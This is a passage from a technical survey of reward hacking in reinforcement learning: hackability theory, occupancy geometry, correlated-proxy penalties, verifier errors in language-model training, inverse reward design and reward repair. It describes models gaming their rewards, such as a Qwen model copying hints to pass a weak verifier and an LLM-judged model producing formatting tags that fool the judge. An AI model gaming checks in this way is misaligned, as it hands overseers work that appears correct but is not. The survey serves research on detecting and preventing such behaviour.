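In one example, a robot cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A proxy that ignores differences in value between rooms can also be hackable or unhackable. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy of 1 per room is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together,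 worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

The safe cases depend on the robot having only eight policies, one for each set of rooms. Suppose it can also choose among these sets at random each day, and the proxy leaves out the kitchen. Cleaning only the kitchen every day has a true value of 1 and a proxy value of 0. Cleaning the whole house with a one-in-six chance each day, and otherwise nothing, has an average true value of 0.5 and an average proxy value of 0.33, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

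Suppose a set of policies contains some policy together with all small variations on it. Skalse and colleagues proved that a proxy is then unhackable, meaning that it allows no reversal like this one, only if it gives every policy in the set the same return or ranks them all exactly as the true reward does. The set of all policies meets this condition. So do the set of policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy and the set of nearly deterministic policies, so limiting the agent to either of these doesn't rule out a reversal.

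The robot illustrates the idea behind the proof. Mixtures of the best policy (clean everything) and the worst (clean nothing) form a scale from 0 to 1. Cleaning only the kitchen is a third of the way up this scale under the true reward and at the bottom under the proxy. Any mixture between those two points, such as cleaning everything one day in six, ranks below the kitchen policy under the true reward and above it under the proxy. An unhackable proxy therefore has to put every policy at the same point on the scale as the true reward does. The full proof also covers agents that can't choose a mixture at the start of an episode, and it relies on return being linear in occupancy.

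They proved the opposite for finite sets of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a finite environment. If the set contains two policies with different occupancies, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Such a proxy can be found by gradually changing the true reward towards one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Before the first pair changes places, its two policies tie, and the reward at that point is unhackable. This result has little practical use because most reinforcement learning algorithms use random policies during training.

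Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is strict. A proxy is hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, even if the difference is tiny or no learner would ever find those policies. The definition also counts behaviour with a high true reward and a low proxy reward, which is mostly harmless because an agent trained on the proxy is unlikely to discover it. A hackable proxy therefore won't necessarily do harm. They cite an earlier study that built proxies for nine settings and found reward hacking in five of them.

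### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain when the harm begins. They represent each policy as a point in a space with one coordinate for every combination of state and action:

$$\eta^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)$$

A policy can be represented as a point with one coordinate for each state $s$ and action $a$. That coordinate is the expected number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The policy's return is the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by the reward for that state and action. A reward is therefore a direction in this space, and policies further in that direction have higher returns. The points for all possible policies form a *polytope*, a solid with flat faces, whose corners are deterministic policies.

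The disagreement between two rewards is the angle between them after removing any part that doesn't affect how they rank policies. An angle of zero means both rewards rank all policies identically.

Suppose the true reward is at 45° to the proxy, and training always moves in the direction that increases the proxy fastest. A random policy usually starts inside the polytope. Each unit of movement there adds 1 to the proxy return and cos 45°, or 0.71, to the true return. Eventually the policy reaches a face of the polytope and can continue only along it.

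If the perpendicular to that face is 20° from the proxy, on the same side as the true reward, each further unit of movement raises the proxy return by 0.34 and lowers the true return by 0.42. The true return therefore peaks where the policy meets the face. If the true reward were 10° from the proxy, the true return would keep rising, by 0.17 per unit. A policy may meet many faces during training, and the true return can start to fall at each change of direction. The proxy gain per unit of movement never increases during training, and the true return becomes more likely to fall as that gain shrinks.

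Karwowski and colleagues tested this in grid worlds, worlds with a cliff, tree-shaped environments and randomly generated ones. They drew pairs of rewards at random and blended them to get proxies at various angles from the true reward. In 19.3% of 30,400 cases, the true return rose and then fell as optimisation increased. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so this rate doesn't indicate how often their proxies fail.

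The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the true reward is within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy $R_1$. Training should stop before the first step for which

$$\frac{J_{R_1}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{R_1}(\pi_i)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_{i+1}} - \eta^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_1\rVert$$

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of movement, and $\lVert R_1\rVert$ is the largest possible gain, once the same irrelevant parts are removed. Until the gain falls below this threshold, no reward within the angle $\theta$ can be getting worse. In the example, $\theta$ = 45° gives a threshold of 0.71, so training stops at the face, where the gain drops to 0.34. With $\theta$ = 10°, the threshold is 0.17, so training continues.

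The rule prevented the decline in every run, but the average loss of true reward was between 10% and 44%, depending on the environment. The median loss was only about 0.1% in the random environments but over 40% in the cliff worlds. These losses occur because the rule halts training when any reward within the angle might fall, even if most of the others would still rise. If the designer underestimates the angle, the guarantee no longer holds.

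### What a single angle can hide

In the comments on an online post that shares the paper's title, *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation. If a proxy is within $\epsilon$ of the true utility everywhere, maximising it gives a result within $2\epsilon$ of the best possible, so a proxy that is roughly right everywhere does little damage. Wentworth gave the example of the British bounty on dead snakes, which was not even approximately right once people were farming snakes to collect it.

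In the two-region example, the proxy is perfect in A and completely wrong in B. If A contains 95 of every 100 states, the rewards are about 26° apart (ignoring the adjustment for irrelevant parts), which could be mistaken for moderate disagreement throughout. If A contains only 5 of every 100 states, the angle is 154°, but the reference policy might still spend 95% of its time in A, and the designer would then again measure a correlation of 0.9.

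One of the paper's authors replied that the angle gives every state and action equal weight, whereas people judge a proxy by the states that a familiar policy reaches. Many notorious failures involve rewards that are far apart by angle but seem close because people compare them on familiar states. The theory can describe these cases, but its stopping rule is of little use for them, because an accurate estimate of the angle would be so large that the rule would stop training almost immediately. The author thought the results would be most useful when the designer keeps collecting information about the true reward during training, and acknowledged that many of the quantities are hard to estimate.

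Another commenter expected early stopping to end training too soon to be useful. In a Mario game, an agent that learns to move right also becomes more likely, at first, to fall into a pit. To be safe under every possible reward, including one for falling into pits, training would have to stop before the agent cleared the first obstacle. The reply was that a limit on the angle can rule out such a reward, but finding this limit is a big open question.

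### Staying close to the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a reference policy. The proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy does.

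One test case is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true objective is a short total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But autonomous cars optimised for average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the correlation in ordinary driving did not reveal this problem.

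The main theorem limits how much harm a change in occupancy can do:

$$\frac{J(\pi,R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J(\pi,\tilde R) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Here $R$ is the true reward and $\tilde R$ the proxy. $J$ is now the return scaled to an average reward per step, and $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the reference policy. The *chi-squared divergence* $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's occupancy $\mu_\pi$ is from the reference policy's occupancy $\mu_{\text{ref}}$:

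$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1$$

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Subtracting $r$ times the true reward from the proxy leaves an error with variance $1-r^2$. A change in occupancy can increase the average error by at most $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$. Any further gain in the proxy must come from the true reward.

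In the two-region example, moving from 95% of the time in A to 95% in B gives a divergence of

$$\frac{0.05^2}{0.95} + \frac{0.95^2}{0.05} - 1 \approx 17$$

The table applies the theorem to this policy and three others, with $r = 0.9$. The reference policy averages zero on both rewards.

| Policy | Average proxy reward | Divergence | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
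| 95% in B, good and bad states equally | 0 | 17 | at least −2.00 | 0 |
| Bad states of B only | 1 | 39 | at least −1.91 | −1 |
| Good states of A only | 1 | 1.1 | at least 0.60 | 1 |
| Only states with a proxy reward of 1, 95% of the time in A | 1 | 1 | at least 0.63 | 0.90 |

The designer can calculate the guarantee without knowing where the proxy is wrong. A guarantee below −1 is useless here because the true reward can't fall below −1.

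Laidlaw and colleagues therefore train the agent to maximise the proxy minus a penalty of $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, or 0.44 in the example. If the agent can choose its occupancy freely, the policy in the last row of the table maximises this objective. Under this policy, the agent seeks high proxy reward but divides its time between the regions as the reference policy does. It still spends 5% of its time in the bad states of B, because the penalty contains no information about which region is faulty.

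### How this differs from the usual penalty

The usual penalty for moving a language model away from its starting point is based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between the trained model's choice of actions and the initial model's. KL divergence depends on the logarithm of how much more often the new policy does something, while chi-squared divergence depends on the ratio itself. If a policy spends all its time in a state that the reference policy visits once in a million steps, the KL divergence between their occupancies is about 14 and the chi-squared divergence is about a million. The square root in the chi-squared penalty reduces this to 1,000. The difference is smaller for less extreme changes, such as a policy that stays in the bad states of B, which has a KL divergence of 3.7 and a square-root chi-squared divergence of 6.2.

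Comparing actions can also miss large differences in where the agent ends up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin. One policy usually gave only slightly less insulin than the reference policy, but over time the patient's glucose moved far outside the healthy range. Comparing occupancies detects this shift, while comparing actions shows only a small difference. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that no penalty in a broad class based on differences in actions can guarantee an improvement in true reward. The two comparisons are equivalent when a chatbot gives a single response, but they differ for agents that take many steps.

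The researchers compared the penalties in five environments, with five training runs per setting. The environments were traffic control, glucose control, a pandemic simulation whose proxy left out the political downsides of some decisions, a chatbot, and a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot's proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, from which all the tomatoes appeared to be watered. For the chatbot, a small reward model was the proxy and a larger one stood in for the true reward. The table gives the median true reward, and higher is better.

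| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy without penalty | KL penalty on actions | Chi-squared penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
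| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The trained agent did much worse than the reference policy in all five environments without a penalty, but better in all of them with the occupancy penalty. Training with this penalty gave about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward gave in traffic and glucose control, but only 11% in the pandemic simulation. For the chatbot, the occupancy penalty had only a small advantage over the KL penalty.

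These figures are for the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward in each case. A designer who can't measure the true reward couldn't choose the strength this way. However, the occupancy and chi-squared penalties seemed to work well over a wider range of strengths.

Occupancy is usually too hard to compute exactly, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to distinguish the two policies' visits and estimated the divergence from its output. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) counts visits directly, which is possible when states and actions are discrete.

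For every correlation strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves on the reference policy under both rewards, but the theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement for any policy. The method also needs a reasonably good starting point. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) points out that if both the reference policy and the proxy are poor, a strong penalty limits how much the agent can improve, and a weak one lets it exploit the proxy's errors. In the 7×7 grid, if the reference policy never goes through the opening, the divergence is infinite for any policy that does.

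### When a checker accepts wrong answers

Calculating the correlation $r$ requires knowing the true reward for at least a sample of behaviour. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens without that knowledge when developers train language models with automatic checks, such as tests that a program must pass. The checker, or *verifier*, gives a reward of 1 to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest. The analysis assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones.

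Let $p$ be the share of answers the verifier accepts, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The share of correct answers is then $p(1-q)$. If $p$ rises from 60% to 80% while $q$ rises from 30% to 60%, the average reward goes up, but the share of correct answers falls from 42% to 32%. At any moment, correctness is falling if

$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where the dots stand for rates of change. The left side is the loss from accepted answers becoming wrong more often, and the right side is the gain from the verifier accepting more answers.

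Under idealised training with exact gradients, $q$ grows whenever

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

Moving the model's parameters along $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ makes correct answers, accepted errors and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The second term is never negative, and it grows with $q$ if these directions stay the same, so accepted errors tend to reinforce themselves once they are common. The first term can have either sign, and it is positive if changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. This might happen if both kinds of accepted answer share a format that is easier to learn than the task.

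In a simple test problem, how correctness changed during training depended on the starting policy. When 10% of accepted answers were wrong at first, correctness improved throughout training. When 30% were wrong, it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined from the start.

The training record can't show which of these is happening, because its prompts, answers, rewards and gradients would be the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Moya and colleagues proved that no monitor limited to this record can reliably detect accepted errors, and that no correction based on it can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers. This is consistent with the theorem about correlated proxies, because the correlation is itself information about the true reward. A monitor that can judge the answers itself also has information from outside the record.

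The researchers then trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the correct last two digits but errors in earlier digits, so the model could get the reward by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

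The researchers repeated the training with audits that checked whether accepted answers were correct. The algorithm used the results to make audited errors less likely, and was designed to do so without slowing the rise in acceptance. Correctness reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter. Because they had deliberately made errors easy, with the hint and by first training the model on examples of accepted errors, the experiment doesn't show how often verifiers fail this badly.

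### Values that nobody can fully measure

Audits work if someone can recognise a correct answer. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth considers aims that are harder to measure, such as health, education or good research, and examines a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2020. In their model, the world has several valuable features, the proxy counts only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs. As the proxy approaches its maximum, every uncounted feature falls to its lowest possible value, because any resources left in it could go towards a counted feature.

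In Neth's example, the features are happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The true value is $x + y$, but the proxy counts only happiness. The best achievable state has a true value of 6.64, whereas maximising the proxy leads to a happiness of about 4.25 and no beauty. This reduces the true value from 6 to 4.25 if both features start at 3, but increases it from 4 to 4.25 if both start at 2.

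Suppose the optimiser starts with both features at 3 and gives up beauty only when it has to. It can first increase happiness to 3.58, which brings the true value to 6.58. After that it has to trade beauty for happiness, and the true value falls. The limit on resources has the same effect as a face of the polytope.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell argued that maximising a proxy eventually does harm under a condition they call compactness. It requires the states within the resource limit and above any given level of true value to form a closed and bounded set, ignoring the features' lower limits. Neth argues that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It holds in the example even when both features start at 2 and the proxy helps, because the theorem predicts harm only if a feature the proxy leaves out can fall far enough. But the condition also excludes every measure of value that has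 a lower limit, and proxies can fail under those measures too.

Neth proposes a different condition under which maximising the proxy is certain to end in a worse state than the present. A feature the proxy doesn't count must currently be above its minimum, and every achievable state with that feature at its minimum must be worse than the present one. The condition holds when happiness and beauty both start at 3, but not when both start at 2. The result covers only the long run, so it doesn't predict how soon the decline will begin.

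Neth calls a proxy "locally valid" if increasing it also increases the true value near the starting state. When one such proxy stops working, a designer could switch to another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed how to reach the best state this way, but their method requires measuring how strongly each feature affects the true value, and a designer who could do that would hardly need a proxy. A more modest remedy is to stop the agent when the true value starts to fall, which only requires knowing whether it is rising or falling. Even that can be difficult if the agent's effects are delayed or other events are changing the true value at the same time.

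### Learners that get stuck

In the model Neth examines, optimisation always approaches the proxy's maximum, but the agent at the wall never reaches it. With potential-based shaping, the shaped reward ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does. The pair is therefore unhackable and the angle between the two rewards is zero, but the agent can still get stuck at (3,4).

The geometric account can't explain this. In its space, return is linear in occupancy, so any suboptimal policy can improve by moving straight towards an optimal one. A real learner updates a policy's parameters using its own attempts, and the gradient nearly vanishes once almost every attempt ends at the wall.

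The definition of hackability does cover some stuck learners, because it compares all pairs of policies, not only the best ones. Under the proxy that gives 1 at the goal and minus the remaining distance elsewhere, a policy that always ends in the trap earns −4, while a policy that wanders and reaches the goal once in a thousand attempts might earn −5. The proxy ranks the trap policy higher, but the true reward ranks the wandering policy higher, so the two rewards are hackable even though they have the same best policy.

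When an imperfect verifier accepts some wrong answers, a model that gives only those answers earns the same maximum reward as a model that gives only correct ones, so even a perfect planner could choose either.

The theorem about correlated proxies applies to any policy, not just the best one under the proxy. A designer can therefore use it to see that a stuck agent may be doing worse than its reference policy, but it can't get the agent past the wall. It may also give a false alarm about potential-based shaping, because the correlation between a shaped reward and a reward given only at the goal can be weak. Most of the variation in the shaped reward comes from steps towards and away from the goal.

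## Estimating where a proxy can be trusted and correcting it elsewhere

A designer may want to keep a proxy that is known to fail in some places, because it works in many others and a better one takes effort to write. The agent then needs a way to tell where the proxy applies. One clue is the environment the designer had in mind when writing the proxy.

### A reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. The engineer tests a reward on maps that contain only dirt, grass and the target. Later the robot comes across lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, and drives through it.

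A penalty for lava would have changed nothing on the test maps, so an engineer who wanted the agent to avoid lava could easily have written the same reward. *Inverse reward design* formalises this reasoning by assuming that designers tend to write proxies that lead to good behaviour, as judged by the true reward, in the environment they are designing for.

In this method, a reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment $\tilde M$ under the proxy weights $\tilde w$, and records the average feature totals of that behaviour, $\tilde\phi$. The probability that the true weights are $w$ is then

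$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp\bigl(\beta\, w\cdot\tilde\phi\bigr)}{\tilde Z(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $P(w)$ is the robot's initial belief, and $\beta$ is how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing rewards. $\tilde Z(w)$ sums the same exponential over every proxy the designer could have written. Without it, the formula would favour weights that give all behaviour a high reward, even though such weights don't explain why the designer chose this proxy.

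Suppose the robot's route on the training map crosses ten squares of dirt, two of grass and the target. The lava total is zero for this route and every other route on the map, so the weight of lava affects neither the exponential nor $\tilde Z$. If the robot's prior allowed any lava weight from −10 to 10, its posterior allows the same range.

That uncertainty affects the robot's behaviour only if it plans cautiously. The average lava weight is zero, so a robot that maximises its expected reward would treat lava as harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of possible weights $w_i$ and assume the least favourable ones at each step of a route $\xi$:

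$$\xi^* = \arg\max_\xi \sum_{s\in\xi}\,\min_i\; w_i\cdot\phi(s)$$

They also tried using one least favourable set of weights for the whole route, but this worked less well. They suspected this was because a small sample seldom contains a single set of weights that assigns low reward to every kind of ground.

The experiments used grid maps. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. In one version, the robot could recognise lava but had no information about its value. In another, the readings from two sensors matched on every training square but differed on lava, which looked like grass on one sensor and like the target on the other. In both versions, the cautious robot entered lava much less often than a robot that took the proxy literally.

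A harder version gave the robot 50 raw measurements per square and no lava detector. The cautious robot still did well when the designer fitted the reward directly to the measurements. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The literal robot was misled when the classifier labelled lava as the target. The cautious robot faced a harder inference, because it had to explain behaviour planned on the classifier's labels using a reward that was a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

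The same reasoning applies to a distance reward. Suppose a designer rewards each reduction in straight-line distance in the 7×7 grid before it has a wall. Without the wall, a reward for reducing path distance would lead to equally short routes, so the agent can't tell which distance the designer cares about. Once the wall is up, a step down from (3,4) earns −0.12 under straight-line distance and +1 under path distance, while waiting earns 0 under both. An agent that judges each option by the lower of its two possible rewards therefore still waits in the trap if it looks only one move ahead. If it plans the whole route, it leaves, because the walk earns at least 4 under either reward.

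### One reward per environment

Designers usually tune a single reward on several environments, and a change that fixes the behaviour in one can break it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate proxy $\tilde\theta_i$ for each environment $\tilde M_i$. They treat all $N$ proxies as evidence about the same true reward $\theta$:

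$$P(\theta \mid \tilde\theta_{1:N}, \tilde M_{1:N}) \;\propto\; P(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{N} P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, \tilde M_i)$$

Each factor works as in inverse reward design. A map without gravel provides no information about gravel, but another map can supply that information. The robot then maximises its expected reward under the combined belief, without extra caution.

Ratner and colleagues tested this *independent reward design* on people recruited online. Thirty people tuned rewards for five grid maps, and sixty did so for a robot arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both methods, adjusting sliders until the robot followed a path shown on the screen. Averaged over the two studies, separate rewards took 51.4% less time to write, and participants rated the process 84.6% higher for ease of use. In new environments, the gap between the true reward the robot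 earned and the best possible was 69.8% smaller.

Part of this gain could have come from the inference rather than from dividing up the work. To check, the researchers applied the same kind of inference to the jointly tuned rewards. This helped, but separate rewards still did better.

The advantage of separate rewards was smaller across a wider range of grid problems, where they took 25.7% less time and left a 43.6% smaller shortfall. They helped most when each map contained three or four of the five kinds of ground. With only two kinds per map, both methods were easy, and with all five, the designer had to balance all of them at once under either method. The saving in time was significant with five maps but not with three, seven or nine. Participants were also shown the desired path, whereas a real designer has to decide what good behaviour looks like.

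Neither method reveals how a designer would compare two options that are both worse than the best one in training. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the agent asks the designer to choose from a small set of candidate rewards, and it picks the set for which the answer should be most informative. For example, if a cheap daytime flight is always the best choice in training, the agent can offer one reward that would pick a cheaper overnight flight and another that would pick a more expensive daytime flight.

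One test used a 10×10 grid with random walls, where the true reward depended on straight-line distances to 20 objects. The walls forced detours, but straight-line distance was still the right measure because the simulated designer wanted closeness. After as few as five answers, even randomly chosen small sets led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, and actively chosen sets did better still.

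### Repairing a reward with comparisons

These methods infer what a designer meant from the rewards the designer writes or picks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses judgements of behaviour instead. Its method, *Preference-Based Reward Repair*, keeps the proxy and adds a learned correction $g$ for each transition from a state $s$ to a state $s'$ through an action $a$:

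$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \hat r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction starts at zero, and the algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It trains a policy on the current reward.
2. It collects attempts by this policy and by a reference policy.
3. A person compares pairs of attempts, one from each policy, and picks the better one.
4. A neural network learns $g$ from all the comparisons so far.

The reference policy doesn't have to be good. It only has to behave differently enough to expose what is wrong with the trained policy.

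The correction minimises a loss with three parts:

$$\mathcal L(g) = \mathcal L_{\text{pref}} + \frac{\lambda_1}{|\mathcal D^+|}\sum_{\mathcal D^+}\bigl[g(\tau_1)^2 + g(\tau_2)^2\bigr] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|\mathcal D^-|}\sum_{\mathcal D^-} g(\tau_{\text{better}})^2$$

Here $g(\tau)$ is the total discounted correction along an attempt $\tau$. The term $\mathcal L_{\text{pref}}$ is the usual loss for learning from comparisons, which is small when the repaired reward gives the preferred attempts higher totals. The set $\mathcal D^+$ contains the pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly, and the second term discourages any correction to them. The set $\mathcal D^-$ contains the pairs it ranked wrongly. A correction could fix these by raising the better attempt's total or lowering the worse one's, and the third term favours lowering the worse one's.

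That preference reflects how reward hacking usually happens, which is that the proxy gives too much reward for something. In case the proxy has other errors, the algorithm gradually reduces $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ so that the comparisons eventually determine the correction.

The researchers tested the method on the traffic, pandemic, glucose and tomato environments, with three training runs per method. They compared it with learning a reward from scratch, with occupancy regularisation and with other ways of repairing the proxy. By the end, their method matched or beat every alternative and improved on the reference policy in all four environments. After only two updates, it was well ahead in every environment except traffic, where learning from scratch did equally well. It still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was a randomly initialised network.

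Both the comparisons with the reference policy and the special loss helped. With the ordinary loss alone, training was less stable and the true return was lower, because the repaired reward gave too much credit to the reference policy's poor actions. However, in the glucose simulation, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse.

A theorem in the paper guarantees that once the trained policy stops changing between rounds, it is at least as good as the reference policy. The theorem assumes that attempts are compared, without error, by how far each falls short of the best behaviour. In the experiments, a simulated judge instead compared total true rewards and sometimes made mistakes.

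### Finding two bad cells

Suppose the proxy in the 7×7 grid rewards each reduction in straight-line distance and penalises each increase equally. The right move in both bad cells is down, but the proxy ranks other moves at least as high, so such a repair would need comparisons between down and those moves.

| Cell | Down | Up | Into the wall | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3,4) | −0.12 | −0.12 | 0 | −1.00 |
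| (3,3) | −0.35 | +0.12 | 0 | −0.98 |

Raising the reward for the two downward moves would be enough to guide the greedy agent. Lowering the rewards for the competing moves takes four corrections, because each cell has a move up and a move into the wall. But raising rewards is riskier if the agent adds up its rewards. If a step down from (3,4) earned +0.1, the agent could step down and back up repeatedly and gain 0.22 per lap, just as it could with the progress bonus. Lowering rewards creates no such loop, which is a good reason for the third term in the loss.

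Comparing two four-move attempts from (1,4) reveals the first error. The greedy agent goes right twice and then pushes against the wall twice, for a total reward of 2.00. The reference policy goes right twice and then down twice to (3,2), beside the opening, for a total reward of 1.53. A person who knows where the opening is prefers the second attempt. The attempts differ only in their last two moves, so the natural correction is to lower the reward for pushing against the wall by at least 0.24 per push.

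Correcting (3,4) alone doesn't free the agent, so a second round of comparisons has to reveal the error at (3,3). The agent's attempts are a good place to look for such errors, since most near-side starts lead to the trap. Checking near-side cells at random would find a bad one only about 10% of the time.

The outcome depends on how the person judges the attempts. Someone who prefers whichever attempt ends nearer the goal on the screen would choose the one that ends in the trap. The proxy ranks the two attempts the same way, so the pair goes into $\mathcal D^+$, and the loss discourages the correction the agent needs. Someone who cares only about whether the agent reaches the goal would see two failures and have no preference. The reference policy would then have to reach the goal at least occasionally before the agent could learn anything from the comparisons.

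### Discounting uncertain rewards

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reduces the agent's trust in rewards automatically. The agent keeps several estimates of each action's value and scores the action by

$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\bigl(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\bigr)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average estimate, $\sigma_m$ measures how much the estimates disagree, and $\sigma_h$ measures how much human annotators disagree about the reward. The other symbols are constants that set the strength of the discount. With Singha's settings, an action with an average value of 4 and a total disagreement of 1 scores only 2.

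The main test was a 10×10 grid with a goal worth 10 and three decoy squares that gave a reward of 4 on each visit but were bad under the true reward. Over the last 100 training episodes, an ordinary DQN agent visited the decoys 4,289.5 times on average and the discounting agent 274 times, or 93.6% fewer. But the discounting agent's average reward was only 1.23. An agent that walked directly to the goal would have received about 8 after the penalty of 0.1 per step, so the discounting agent probably seldom reached it.

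Singha assumes that rewards are less accurate where uncertainty is higher. The test made this partly true by design, since one of the three simulated annotators was five times as noisy on decoys as elsewhere. But annotator noise doesn't explain the whole effect. In a smaller grid, discounting only by the disagreement between value estimates reduced decoy visits from 16.2 to 4, and adding the annotators' disagreement reduced them to about zero.

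The formula also works only for positive values. If an action's value is −4, the same discount changes its score to −2, so uncertainty makes the action look better. An agent trained on minus the distance to the goal would therefore favor the actions it knew least about, unless the designer first shifted the rewards.

### Steering towards flat regions

Training can also favour policies for which the reward model is likely to be accurate. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the assumption that the true reward changes gradually between similar answers. If a reward model gives two nearly identical answers very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. They therefore try to keep the language model away from sharp peaks in the reward, by maximising

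$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the language model's parameters, $J$ is the average proxy reward, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is large where a small change in the parameters would change the reward a lot. It increases training time only modestly. In one experiment it lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the answers took 7.4 seconds.

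The table compares this penalty with the usual KL penalty for several sizes of the Qwen 2.5 language model. The first three rows give the percentage of answers that another language model preferred to a reference answer. The last two rows give the percentage of correct answers in school mathematics after training with a language model as the judge.

| Task and number of parameters | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
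|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions, 0.5 billion | 12.8 | 16.9 | 18.5 |
| Following instructions, 1.5 billion | 21.7 | 27.6 | 29.2 |
| Following instructions, 3 billion | 44.2 | 52.8 | 59.2 |
| Mathematics, 0.5 billion | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Mathematics, 1.5 billion | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

The larger mathematics model answered 37.5% of problems correctly before training, so training without a penalty removed most of an ability it already had. Ackermann and colleagues found that training without the penalty produced answers full of brackets and invented formatting tags, which fooled the judge. The gradient grew as this behaviour began, so a sudden increase in its size may be a useful warning sign.

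Their theory covers only errors that produce sharp peaks. They acknowledge that the penalty could favour a flat region where the reward is wrong, although they knew of no proxy with such a region. Straight-line distance seems to have one behind a wall. Between (3,4) and (5,4), on opposite sides of the wall, the straight-line distance to the goal falls from 4 to 2 while the path distance falls from 8 to 2. The proxy therefore changes more gradually than the true distance, which is the reverse of what the theory assumes. The policy gradient also nearly vanishes once most attempts end in the trap, so the penalty does not push the agent to leave.

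### Preparing for the least favourable reward

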